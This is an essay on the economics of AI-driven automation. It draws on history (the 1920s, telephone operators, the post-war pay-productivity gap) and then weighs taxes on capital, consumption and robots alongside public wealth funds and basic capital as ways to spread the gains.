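The rich received a growing share of income. In *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998* (2003), Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez used tax records to estimate that the top 1% received about 14% of income in 1920 and almost 20% in 1928, leaving out capital gains. The economist Gene Smiley argued that part of this rise reflects cuts in tax rates, which gave rich people less reason to hide income.

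William Trufant Foster and Waddill Catchings warned in *The Road to Plenty* (1928) that consumers would not receive enough money to buy what industry could make. After the 1929 crash, many people thought events had proved them right. Marriner Eccles, who ran the Federal Reserve from 1934 to 1948, later compared the 1920s to a poker game in which a few players had won most of the chips. The others could keep playing only by borrowing, and the game stopped when their credit ran out.

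The shift in income was too small to explain the Depression by itself. If the top 1% spent 30 cents of an extra dollar and everyone else spent 80 cents, moving 5% or 6% of income to the top would reduce consumption by roughly 2.5% to 3% of income, but output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Peter Temin also argued in *Did Monetary Forces Cause the Great Depression?* (1976) that consumption did not fall as a share of income during the 1920s, though it should have if weak purchasing power had been building up.

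Eccles's point about borrowing partly answers Temin. Households' non-mortgage debt roughly doubled relative to their incomes in the 1920s as people bought cars and furniture on instalments. Martha Olney's *Avoiding Default* (1999) shows why this made them vulnerable. A buyer who missed a payment could lose the car and everything already paid towards it, so when incomes became uncertain in 1930, families cut other spending to keep up their instalments. But they had borrowed for many reasons besides low pay, including that cars were new and lenders had only recently begun to finance them on a large scale.

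The monetary explanation accounts better for the depth of the slump. Unequal incomes may have left spending more dependent on credit, but the collapse of the banks turned a recession into a depression. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz showed that the stock of money shrank by about a third between 1929 and 1933 as thousands of banks failed and the Federal Reserve did too little to save them. Prices fell by about a quarter, which made fixed debts harder to repay. In *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (1985), Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found that countries that left the gold standard earlier, and so could expand their money supply, recovered earlier. American output also began to grow quickly after the country left gold in 1933, before the government had done much to redistribute income.

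Field estimates that private firms produced at least a third more in 1941 than in 1929 with hardly any more hours of work, so the economy had to grow a great deal just to restore the old number of jobs. The US government did much more to spread the gains than Britain's had in the nineteenth century. Between 1935 and 1938 Congress created Social Security, protected the right to form unions and set a national minimum wage. Then the war brought full employment, wage controls and a top income tax rate of 94%. *The Great Compression* (1992), by Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo, gave its name to the sharp narrowing of pay gaps in the 1940s. That narrowing came about twenty years after the factories had electrified, and it might have taken much longer without the war.

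A modern central bank would lend to failing banks and would not let the money supply fall by a third. That makes a repeat of 1933 unlikely, even if AI shifts income further than electric motors did. But these measures wouldn't stop a milder and longer shortfall in demand caused by too much saving when interest rates can't be cut further.

### The telephone operators

Telephone companies were automating during the same two decades. In 1920, operators connected calls by hand at a switchboard, one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, then began installing equipment that let callers dial for themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares about 2,800 small and medium-sized cities, of which 261 had switched to dialling by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators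 fell by 50% to 80%. This removed about 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group that AT&T mostly hired.

Feigenbaum and Gross matched census records to family trees from a genealogy website so they could follow operators whose surnames changed when they married. Most operators left the job within ten years even in cities that did not automate it. In cities that did, the proportion who were still operators after a decade was about a third lower. Operators from those cities were also more likely to have stopped working altogether, and those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. A 1933 government report followed 78 displaced operators. A year later, 51 had found work again, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

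Women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and were as likely to have a job as young women in other cities. More of them became secretaries or typists, and others, especially the youngest, worked in restaurants. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in young women's wages, although their data are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10% in either direction. Imas tells Patel that the operators found other work at lower pay, which fits the women who lost their jobs better than the ones who came after them.

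Other employers found uses for the young women AT&T no longer hired, but cheaper calls did not create those jobs. AT&T usually asked for higher rates when it installed the dialling equipment, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so the company seems to have kept much of the gain. In cities where the Depression hit hardest, however, young women's employment fell after the switch. New jobs depended on customers with money to spend, so even people who expect AI to create plenty of new kinds of work have good reason to worry about demand.

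The slow pace of automation also helped. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work fully. Each city switched suddenly, but the rest of the country was still hiring operators. Office software can reach every city in the same month, and general-purpose AI could also do the secretarial jobs that the next generation would have moved into.

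### When pay kept up, and when it fell behind

In the quarter-century after the Second World War, typical American workers' pay rose almost as fast as productivity. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel estimate in *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015) that productivity rose by 97% between 1948 and 1973, and typical workers' hourly pay and benefits by 91%. From 1973 to 2014, productivity rose by 72% and typical pay by 9%.

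Some of the early success came from bargaining. In 1950 General Motors and the car workers' union signed a five-year contract that raised pay in line with consumer prices, plus roughly 2% a year for productivity. Unions represented about a third of American employees at the time, and other firms copied their terms. Taxes and public spending also helped, through Social Security, roads and free college places for veterans. Home ownership rose too, from 44% of households in 1940 to 62% in 1960. But a house doesn't pay its owner a share of industrial profits, and most families still depended on wages to benefit from new machines.

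Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) likens recent decades in the United States to early nineteenth-century Britain. Both periods raise the same measurement problem. Since the 1970s, the prices American consumers pay have risen faster than the prices of what American workers produce, partly because investment goods such as computers became much cheaper. This explains some of the gap between productivity and pay. Much of the rest arose because high earners' pay grew faster than typical pay.

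Acemoglu and Restrepo mainly blame automation. In *Automation and New Tasks*, they estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour by about 0.5% a year, while new tasks raised it by the same amount. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss grew to 0.7% a year and the gain shrank to 0.35%. They infer both figures from changes in labour's share of income within industries, so a fall in that share for some other reason could be mistaken for automation. Their *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) gives stronger evidence. It compares the pay of 500 groups of workers, defined by age, sex, education, ethnicity and birthplace, and finds that the groups whose routine work was easiest to automate fell furthest behind. Automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in pay between groups from 1980 to 2016, after allowing for imports, unions and market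 power.

Technology alone does not easily explain why pay has fallen behind productivity. If automation drove the gap, pay should fall behind fastest when productivity grows fastest, but Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found little sign of this in *Productivity and Pay* (2018). When productivity growth rose by one percentage point, the middle worker's pay growth rose by 0.7 to 1 point. Productivity growth was still raising pay, but something else was holding it down.

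Market power is one possible explanation for the fall in labour's share of income. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, in *The Rise of Market Power* (2020), estimate that the average American firm charged 21% more than the cost of producing one more unit in 1980, and 61% more in 2016. If wages were $60 of every $100 of production costs, that increase would have cut them from 50% of sales to 37%, a much larger drop than the actual fall in labour's share. Much of the extra margin must therefore have paid for overheads, such as research and marketing, which also include wages.

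Trade with China did severe damage in particular places. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson's *The China Syndrome* (2013) attributes about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this trade. But typical pay had begun to lag behind productivity well before 1990. The decline of unions fits the timing better. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld's *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2011) attributes to it about a third of the growth in wage inequality among men from 1973 to 2007, and a fifth among women. Congress also left the minimum wage unchanged through most of the 1980s while prices rose, and cut the top income tax rate from 70% to 28%.

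These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together. A firm that can automate a job or move it abroad has less reason to give in to a union, and a weak union can't do much to slow either. Comparing countries helps to separate the causes. German manufacturers installed several times as many robots per worker as American ones. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *German Robots* (2017) that the robots reduced factory employment, mostly because firms hired fewer young people, but did not reduce total employment. Existing workers were more likely to stay with their employer, though some accepted lower pay. Both countries had the technology, but German workers had stronger unions and works councils, which give staff a say in how a firm reorganises.

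By 2026 typical American pay had lagged behind productivity for about as long as British pay did in the period Allen describes, and no surge in pay like Britain's after 1840 had ended the lag. In 1950 General Motors agreed to share its productivity gains with a union that could stop its assembly lines. AI could make such contracts harder to repeat, because an employer whose software can keep working through a strike has much less reason to sign one. Workers would then have to get their share through taxes or through owning some of the capital.

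## Which taxes can spread the gains, and at what cost?

Governments can tax the owners of capital and pay the money to people whose wages have fallen behind. In the $100 economy used earlier, suppose the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. Wages fall by $10 to $50 and capital income rises to $50, so replacing the lost wages takes a fifth of capital income. If output also grows by 20%, workers receive half of $120, the same $60 as before. Restoring their 60% share would still take a fifth of capital income, or $12 out of $60.

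| Output | Labour share | Wages | Capital income | Tax on capital income that keeps workers at $60 | Tax that keeps them at 60% of output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 50% | $50 | $50 | 20% | 20% |
| $120 | 50% | $60 | $60 | 0% | 20% |
| $120 | 30% | $36 | $84 | 29% | 43% |
| $200 | 10% | $20 | $180 | 22% | 56% |

These taxes would come on top of existing ones. Capital income here includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, about $16 of every $100 in the United States. The $10 in the first row is 29% of what owners have left after that money is subtracted.

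Such a tax would also support demand. With Imas's marginal propensities to consume, moving the $10 back to workers raises consumption by $7. The transfer brings back the jobs only if people spend the money on things that other people make.

Governments may have less money to start with, because many tax wages more heavily than capital. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model an EU economy in which machines take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks. Output grows by 12%, and tax revenue grows by less. If hospitals and schools expand by the 11.3% that people want, the deficit rises by nearly 1% of output. They could expand by 7.3% without increasing the deficit.

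If foreigners own the new capital, the deficit rises even when public services don't expand, because much of the income leaves the country before anyone spends it there. The model has no unemployment, so it leaves out the benefits that displaced workers would claim.

### What governments can tax

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise:

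maximum revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + responsiveness × labour share)

The most a wage tax can raise depends on the labour share of output and on how much less people work when the tax cuts their take-home pay. If this responsiveness is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, and under 10% when the share is 10%. American governments collect about 25% of output from all taxes together, which is more than a wage tax could raise if the labour share fell below about 29%.

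The main alternatives differ in who pays and how people avoid them:

| What is taxed | Who bears it | Effect on investment | How people avoid it | If wages are a small part of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits and other capital income | Owners at first, workers too if firms invest less | Lowers it unless firms can deduct its full cost | Reporting profits abroad, delaying the sale of shares | Raises more |
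| Wealth | Owners | Discourages saving | Moving assets, undervaluing private firms | Raises more |
| Land and other rents | Owners of the scarce asset | Little | Disguising rents as ordinary returns | Still works, but land alone raises little |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends | Little | Undeclared sales, doing the work at home | Works if owners consume |
| Robots and computing power | Firms, then their customers | Lowers it | Relabelling machines, computing abroad | Raises more, but slows growth |
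| AI services sold to households | Households | Little | Buying from untaxed foreign sellers | Works if owners consume |

### Profits and rents

Economists divide profit into a normal return, which is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, and rent, which is anything above that. Taxing rent does not discourage investment. Suppose investors need a 10% return, and the government taxes profits at 40% but lets firms deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately. A firm that invests $100 saves $40 in tax, so it puts in $60 of its own money. If the project returns $110, the government takes $44 and the firm keeps $66, which is still a 10% return. If the project returns $150, the government takes $60 in exchange for its $40. The government has in effect bought 40% of the project, so any investment worth making without the tax is still worth making.

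This works fully only if the government also refunds its share of losses. It is also hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. An AI company that earns 50% a year may seem to be collecting rent, but its early investors might not have invested if they had expected the government to take most of that return.

Researchers disagree about how much rent AI will produce and who will collect it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that owners of AI models charge a markup worth a quarter of the value added in office-type work. Without the markup, competition eliminates the surplus, and a robot tax or corporate tax raises little in the long run. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect computers and robots to be the scarce input instead, because software is easy to copy. They conclude that only policies that reach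 the income from this hardware, or spread its ownership, can reduce inequality for long.

The best paid-for models are only slightly better than free ones, which supports Growiec and colleagues' argument, because companies can't charge much when customers can get something almost as good for free. But income from hardware is mostly a normal return on investment, so taxing it discourages people from building more hardware.

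A small country can struggle to tax either kind of income. If the models and computers are abroad, its government can tax payments as they leave the country, but tax treaties commonly cap such taxes at between a few per cent and about 15%.

Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce the supply. But Trammell and Patel point out that a government can't collect more from land and other natural resources than they earn, because nobody would want to own them if it did. These resources earn about 5% of income, so even a tax that took all of their earnings would replace only half of the $10 in lost wages.

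### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue if wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Their main argument is that a steady consumption tax doesn't penalise saving. With a 25% tax on purchases, someone with $1,000 can buy $800 worth of goods today, or earn 5% interest and buy $840 worth next year, so waiting still earns 5%. With a 20% tax on capital income instead, the $1,000 would grow to only $1,040, so waiting would earn 4%.

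The 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on all wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. It is therefore more progressive than it looks, because wealthy people who earn no wages still pay it when they spend their fortunes. It is harder on pensioners, who already paid tax on their wages and would pay again when they spent their savings.

Consumption tax rates would have to be high. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax replacing all US taxes would need a rate of about 37.5%, compared with 31% for a single tax on personal income. Redistribution would raise the rate further, and because workers pay the tax too, the government would have to collect more than they gain. In the $100 economy, consumption was $78 after the labour share fell. If workers did 60% of that spending and received all the revenue, the government would have to collect $25, almost a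 third of consumer spending, to leave them $10 better off, because they would pay $15 of the tax themselves.

A larger problem is that a consumption tax collects nothing from money that owners never spend, and saving by these same owners could leave demand short. Korinek and Lockwood therefore describe a second stage, in which AI companies or AI systems reinvest nearly everything, most output never reaches human consumers, and the government has to tax the capital itself.

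A higher tax on capital can raise more money at first but less later, because it leaves less capital to grow. Suppose $100 of capital would grow by 20% a year without a tax. A 4% tax, taken after each year's growth, raises $4.80 in the first year and leaves the capital growing by about 15% a year. A 20% tax raises $24 in the first year, but the capital then shrinks by 4% a year. By the tenth year, the lower tax raises more per year.

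In the model's simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4% a year. If expecting to be much richer later makes people less willing to postpone consumption, the best tax rate rises to about 11% in this example.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that AI systems beyond human control would let people tax them. If people remained in control, he thinks the world would be rich enough to afford losing some investment. He adds that most countries already tax capital, perhaps because doing so makes the economic system seem legitimate to people who own little.

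### Should capital go untaxed in the long run?

Much of the resistance to taxing capital comes from Kenneth Judd (1985) and Christophe Chamley (1986), who separately concluded that a government should eventually stop taxing it. In Judd's main model, workers spend their whole wage and capitalists do all the saving, and the conclusion holds even if the government cares only about workers. Suppose capitalists keep saving only if they earn 5% after tax. If the government takes half the return, capital has to earn 10% before tax, so capitalists let machines wear out until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. With less equipment, workers earn lower wages, and in the long run they lose more in wages than they receive from the tax.

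Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that this conclusion does not follow from the models. The original argument assumed that the economy would settle into a steady state. Straub and Werning solved for the whole path of taxes and found that the answer depends on how owners react to an expected tax.

Some people save more when they expect a lower return, like someone who wants a fixed sum for retirement. If owners behave this way, they save more now when they expect higher taxes later, which raises wages and tax revenue. A government that cares only about workers then does best by raising the tax over time. The rate never returns to zero, and capital eventually falls to the lowest level the economy can sustain. If the government has no other spending to pay for, the tax on wealth approaches 100%.

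If owners instead save less when they expect a lower return, the best tax eventually falls to zero, but it may take centuries to drop below 1% of wealth. If the government starts with enough debt, the best policy in Chamley's model can also be to tax capital at the highest permitted rate forever.

Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, argues that both extreme answers come from an oddity in how mathematics treats infinity and matter little for real policy. That seems right, because both depend on owners believing a promise about tax rates generations ahead, which no parliament can make.

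The mechanism in Judd's model remains a serious concern while workers need machines to earn their wages. If machines could produce without workers, a smaller capital stock would do less harm to wages but more harm to growth, because output would depend almost entirely on how fast owners added machines. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and owners reinvest four-fifths of that, so the economy grows by 8%. A 25% tax on capital income, paid out to people who spend it, would lower growth to 6%. After 30 years the economy would be nearly six times its original size instead of ten times.

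### Robots and computing power

A more basic problem with taxing the machines themselves is that it can lead firms to choose a more expensive way to produce. Suppose a machine does a job for $90 that a person does for $100. A $15 tax raises the machine's cost to $105, so the firm hires the person instead. The job then costs $10 more than it would have without the tax, and the tax raises nothing. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that governments should not tax goods used in production if they can tax everything else flexibly enough.

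Korinek and Lockwood apply the same principle to taxes on tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure use of their models. They would tax a family's subscription to an AI tutor but exempt a factory's use of the same model. Value-added taxes already treat other purchases this way. They would mostly reserve taxes on robots and computing power for the second stage, when governments have little else to tax.

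Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, argue for a temporary tax on robots. In their model, robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only people's incomes, not their abilities. If it gives too much help to people on a clerk's income, an engineer may choose to work a few hours a week, earn the same as a clerk and collect the same help. A tax on robots narrows the gap between the engineer's wage and the clerk's. This makes cutting hours less attractive to the engineer, so the government can give clerks more help.

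The best tax on robots is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and then zero. It helps older workers who chose their occupation before the robots arrived and can't retrain. Younger people can still choose their occupation, and generous support for routine workers would give them less reason to learn other skills. Keeping to this plan would be hard, because in every later decade the government would again want to help that decade's routine workers.

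MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best tax at a similarly modest 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. If firms spent $10 of every $100 of output on robots, a 3.7% tax would raise only 37 cents per $100 of output. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, they find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality is rising. A robot tax is useful only if having fewer robots would narrow the pay gap, which a wide gap doesn't guarantee.

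These models assume that spending never falls short. *The AI Layoff Trap* justifies its much larger tax per task by assuming that spending can fall short.

Earlier automation widened the gap between routine workers and others, but AI seems to narrow it by replacing well-paid office work. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs, and predicts that this could happen soon.

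In 2017, Bill Gates gave a simpler reason for a robot tax. It would replace the income tax that displaced workers used to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues answer that automation raises output and total tax revenue in their model, so there is no loss to replace. Bastani and colleagues also find that revenue rises, but not by enough to pay for the public services that people in a richer country want. Gates was therefore right to expect pressure on budgets, but a robot tax is a poor way to relieve it, and legislators would first have to decide which machines and software count as robots.

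### Capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, though they accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would be more efficient in a fully automated economy. A flat consumption tax would let capital ownership keep concentrating among the people who save most, and Trammell and Patel worry about the political power that would come with it. A progressive consumption tax could work in principle, but rich people could postpone their spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

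They expect some parts of redistribution to become easier. Governments would no longer have to worry about discouraging hard work, and voters may find it fairer to tax an inherited fortune than a salary. Inheritances are an especially good target because taxing them should discourage saving less than other capital taxes would. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

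Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. They propose this to limit inequality, but it would also support demand.

The hardest problem is that investors can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor can't easily move a factory, but can build all new ones in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor reinvests all of it, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. If capital earned 100% a year, this would take less than a year. The shift is faster still if equipment wears out quickly, because the investor can also put the replacements in the low-tax country.

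Investors now hesitate to build where skilled workers are scarce, but robot factories would not need those workers. Tax havens could also become harder to pressure. A haven with few people has a small economy today, so other countries can punish it at little cost to themselves. But if growth depended only on capital, the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow all the others.

Recent experience supports their pessimism about coordination. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals. But in June 2025 the G7 countries accepted that American-owned groups should be exempt from its main provisions. The same month, Canada dropped a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

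A global tax high enough to stop wealth from concentrating therefore looks infeasible for now. Offsetting a ten-point fall in the labour share would take much lower rates, and large countries can probably collect such a tax without cooperation from others, because companies want to sell to customers there. Rent is the safest part of capital income to tax, since investors who earn far more than they need to justify investing have less reason to leave.

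### Making people cheaper to employ

Governments can also tax work less, or subsidise it. In the slump described earlier, output fell from $100 to $93 and workers' income from $60 to $53. Fornaro and Wolf propose that the government pay part of firms' wage bills, funded by a tax on capitalists that doesn't depend on what they invest. A cut in payroll taxes would have the same effect. Either policy lowers inflation and gives workers more to spend.

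Solving their model with their values shows that a subsidy of about 2% of wages is enough to restore full employment without any cut in the real interest rate. It costs capitalists about $1.30 a year, and raises output to about $107 and workers' income to about $62. The effect is so large because, in the model, workers spend all the extra money, firms invest more when sales rise, and the central bank never raises the real interest rate in response. In practice the effect would probably be much smaller. Once everyone has a job, the extra consumption from a subsidy pushes up interest rates and leaves less for investment.

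A subsidy of this size supports spending but doesn't change which tasks firms automate. Machines do the newly automated tasks about 23% more cheaply than people, so the government would have to pay roughly that share of the wage to get firms to use people for those tasks again. The cost would grow each time the machines improved.

The case for removing existing taxes that favour machines is stronger. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), argue that American taxes fall too heavily on labour and encourage too much automation. They estimate that the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would have raised employment by about 4%.

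If paid work became rare, a subsidy for it would reach few people. Weinzierl would still prefer large work subsidies, including for meaningful work with little market value, to a basic income. Korinek and Lockwood cite Korinek and Megan Juelfs, who find that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as friendships or structure in their day. Otherwise, people are better off receiving the money unconditionally and choosing for themselves whether to work.

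### Laws and proposals

South Korea's 2017 law, the one most often called a robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Research cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests this change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. The European Parliament rejected a proposed robot tax in 2017.

The United States moved the other way in July 2025, when Congress permanently restored companies' right to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. A profitable company that spends $1 million on servers can cut that year's federal tax bill by $210,000, instead of spreading the saving over several years. As in the 40% example, this leaves normal returns untaxed, which is what many economists recommend. But companies that borrow to buy the servers can also deduct the interest, so the tax system can subsidise the investment. Ending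 one of the two deductions would raise money from capital without a new tax on AI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for higher taxes on the AI industry. According to *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026), he thinks a universal basic income could become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

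The choice of tax depends largely on which companies gain from AI. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gains will go to the banks, retailers and law firms that use it, and a tax on AI developers alone would miss those gains. A general tax on profits would reach both developers and users. A higher capital gains tax would reach shareholders in every industry, but they pay it only when they sell. American heirs owe no capital gains tax on gains made before the owner died, so the richest families can avoid much of the tax by borrowing against their shares and never selling. Ending this exemption would probably matter more than raising the rate.

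For the nearer future, Amodei suggests tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people forced into worse-paid jobs. Incentives to keep staff are expensive for each job they save, because most of the money goes to employers that would have kept those jobs anyway. Wage insurance is better targeted. If it covered half the loss, someone who went from an $80,000 job to one paying $50,000 would receive $15,000 a year. It would have helped the telephone operators who found only worse-paid work, but it pays nothing to people who can't find a job.

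## What would giving everyone a share of the capital do?

A government could give everyone a share of the capital instead of taxing owners every year and handing out the money. On the island, workers no longer needed jobs once each owned a large enough share of the nets and harvesters. In a real economy, the result would depend on how much people owned, how soon their shares paid out, and whether they spent that income as freely as wages.

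### How much people would need to own

Imas considers wider ownership the most promising remedy for weak demand, because it gives families both money to spend and assets to invest. He doesn't calculate how much they would need to own, but his numbers imply an answer. In his example, output falls from 100 to about 52 when the labour share drops to 5%. Baseline consumption is 40, so output can stay at 100 only if people spend 60 cents of the average dollar of income. Workers have an MPC out of income of 0.9 and owners 0.2, so workers need 57.1% of all income:

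(57.1 × 0.9) + (42.9 × 0.2) = 60

Wages provide 5 of the 57.1. The other 52.1 has to come from capital income, which totals 95, so workers need about 55% of that income.

That would only keep sales at their old level. If the machines could produce 200, workers would need 85% of capital income for everything to sell. They would need a smaller share if firms invested some of the output. In Imas's version with investment, workers would need 58% of capital income to keep output at 100 if firms invested 15% of output, and 35% if firms invested 30%. American households outside the richest tenth own about 12% of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts. Raising that figure to 55% would mean moving roughly $28 trillion of shares to them.

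The calculation also assumes that workers spend dividends as they spend wages. If they don't, they need to own more:

| Workers' MPC out of dividends | Share of capital income they need |
|---:|---|
| 0.9 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 96% |
| 0.5 | Even 100% is not enough (output reaches 83) |

People might save more of a dividend because it rises and falls with profits, or because they could no longer count on finding a job if it stopped. But someone who has lost a salary may have little else to live on, so they might spend most of it. The Swedish and American studies of shareholders described earlier suggest that people treat dividends more like income than like a rise in share prices, but most of those shareholders also had other income.

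Bayraktar's model leaves out demand shortfalls. Prices adjust freely, so ownership matters only through who receives the profits from automation and how much they save. In the bad scenario, raising the share of those profits that goes to domestic households from 15% to 60% increases consumption by 1.2% and the capital stock by 2.1%. The effect is small partly because households receive the profits in proportion to the wealth they already have. The result therefore measures the effect of keeping more of the profits in the country, not of giving everyone an equal stake.

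The good scenario is more useful for judging equal stakes. Total consumption is 18% higher than without automation, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less. They own less than a sixth as much capital as the average household, so higher profits don't make up for their lower pay.

Bayraktar also calculates that, with today's ownership, a $1 rise in the value of AI companies adds only 1.6 cents to consumption. This is based on the richest group spending 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and everyone else spending 7.5 cents. At the same rates, giving everyone else 55% of the shares would raise the figure only to 4.5 cents. Wider ownership therefore has to come with cash payouts to raise spending much.

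### A fund, an account or a cheque

Suppose capital income is $50 in an economy that produces $100. A public wealth fund that owns a fifth of the capital on behalf of the whole population receives $10 a year. A 20% tax on capital income raises the same $10. If the government shares the money equally, each person receives the same amount under either policy. Growiec and colleagues therefore regard universal basic capital, which gives every person an ownership stake, and a basic income paid from capital taxes as two ways to achieve the same result. They add that the basic income has to rise with capital income, since a fixed payment would fall further behind as machines did more of the work.

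Imas argues that a fund is better because it doesn't discourage investment as a tax might. That is true if the fund buys its shares at the market price, but the fund needs money to buy them. Governments without oil revenue would have to raise taxes, borrow, or take the shares from their owners. Borrowing works only if the shares earn more than the interest, and taxpayers bear the loss if they don't.

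The designs also differ in how much control they give citizens over the capital itself, and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders them on that basis. Under a basic income, citizens have only their vote in elections. A public fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital lets citizens vote as shareholders and collect dividends themselves. The proposal that gives citizens the most control, which Trammell and Ho admit sounds cartoonish, also gives each citizen a switch that can shut down some of the machines.

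Workers won the vote and the welfare state partly because employers needed them and they could strike. People whose work nobody needs may not be able to defend a basic income. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already make large payments to the old and the disabled, whose work employers value little. But many voters expect to be old one day, and most have parents, so pensions may be easier to defend than payments to people who have been out of work for decades.

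Anyone who received cash could also buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide shares instead of cash. People may save too little because they grew up in a world where they could always work. Wide ownership may protect everyone from a few very rich people with too much power. And a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't.

| Design | How people get the stake | Who controls it | Can people sell it? | When it pays | What it holds |
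|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Government buys assets | Managers, under public rules | No | After years of growth | Usually shares and bonds worldwide |
| Personal capital account | Government deposit, family savings | The holder or a fund manager | Usually after a set age | At adulthood or retirement | Usually index funds |
| Worker shares | Employer grants them | Workers or trustees | Often only after some years | With profits, or on leaving | One company |
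| Tax paid in shares | Companies hand over stock | A public body | No, though the public body may | Soon, if it can raise cash | The taxed companies |
| Cash income | No stake | Existing owners | Nothing to sell | At once | Nothing |

Imas wants to ban the sale of personal stakes, so that anyone without a wage still has capital. Russia's privatisation supports his case. In 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies, and many who needed money sold theirs cheaply to managers and investors. But a ban would also stop people from using their capital to start a business or leave a failing town. Letting people sell a year or two of income from their stake, but never the stake itself, would be a reasonable compromise.

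The evidence of little harm to firms is strongest for worker shares. France has long required larger companies to share part of their excess profits with staff, and in 1990 it extended the rule to firms with 50 to 100 employees. Elio Nimier-David, David Sraer and David Thesmar studied that change in *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (2023). The labour share in those firms rose by 1.8 percentage points, low-skilled workers gained most, and investment and productivity didn't change.

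Worker shares are limited because people get them through a job. A company that replaces its staff with software has fewer people to share its profits with, and an AI developer can earn billions with a few thousand employees. The shares also tie a worker's savings to the company that pays their salary, so the worker can lose both at once. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, sharing profits with workers only slightly reduces excessive automation.

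In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies on welfare, resilience, how much power they give people, whether they would work in different AI scenarios, and feasibility. Both work at Google DeepMind, which would presumably be subject to some of these policies. How the designs rank depends on which criterion matters most. Cash is the quickest to start, while a stake gives people more power and keeps up with capital income without a new vote.

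A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated, multi-agent method to assess 24 policies and favoured a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy. Such an assessment organises arguments, so it can't show what the policies would do. A negative income tax is a cash payment that shrinks as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $10,000 that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $8,000 would receive $6,000, and someone earning $20,000 would receive nothing.

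The negative income tax costs much less than paying everyone, and it directs the money to people likely to spend it. In Bayraktar's model, a tax rebate aimed at households with low wealth and low pay gives the poorest low-skilled group more than twice as much as an equal rebate funded by the same revenue. But the saving depends on most people having earnings. If few people had paid work, nearly everyone would receive the full $10,000, and the negative income tax would become a basic income.

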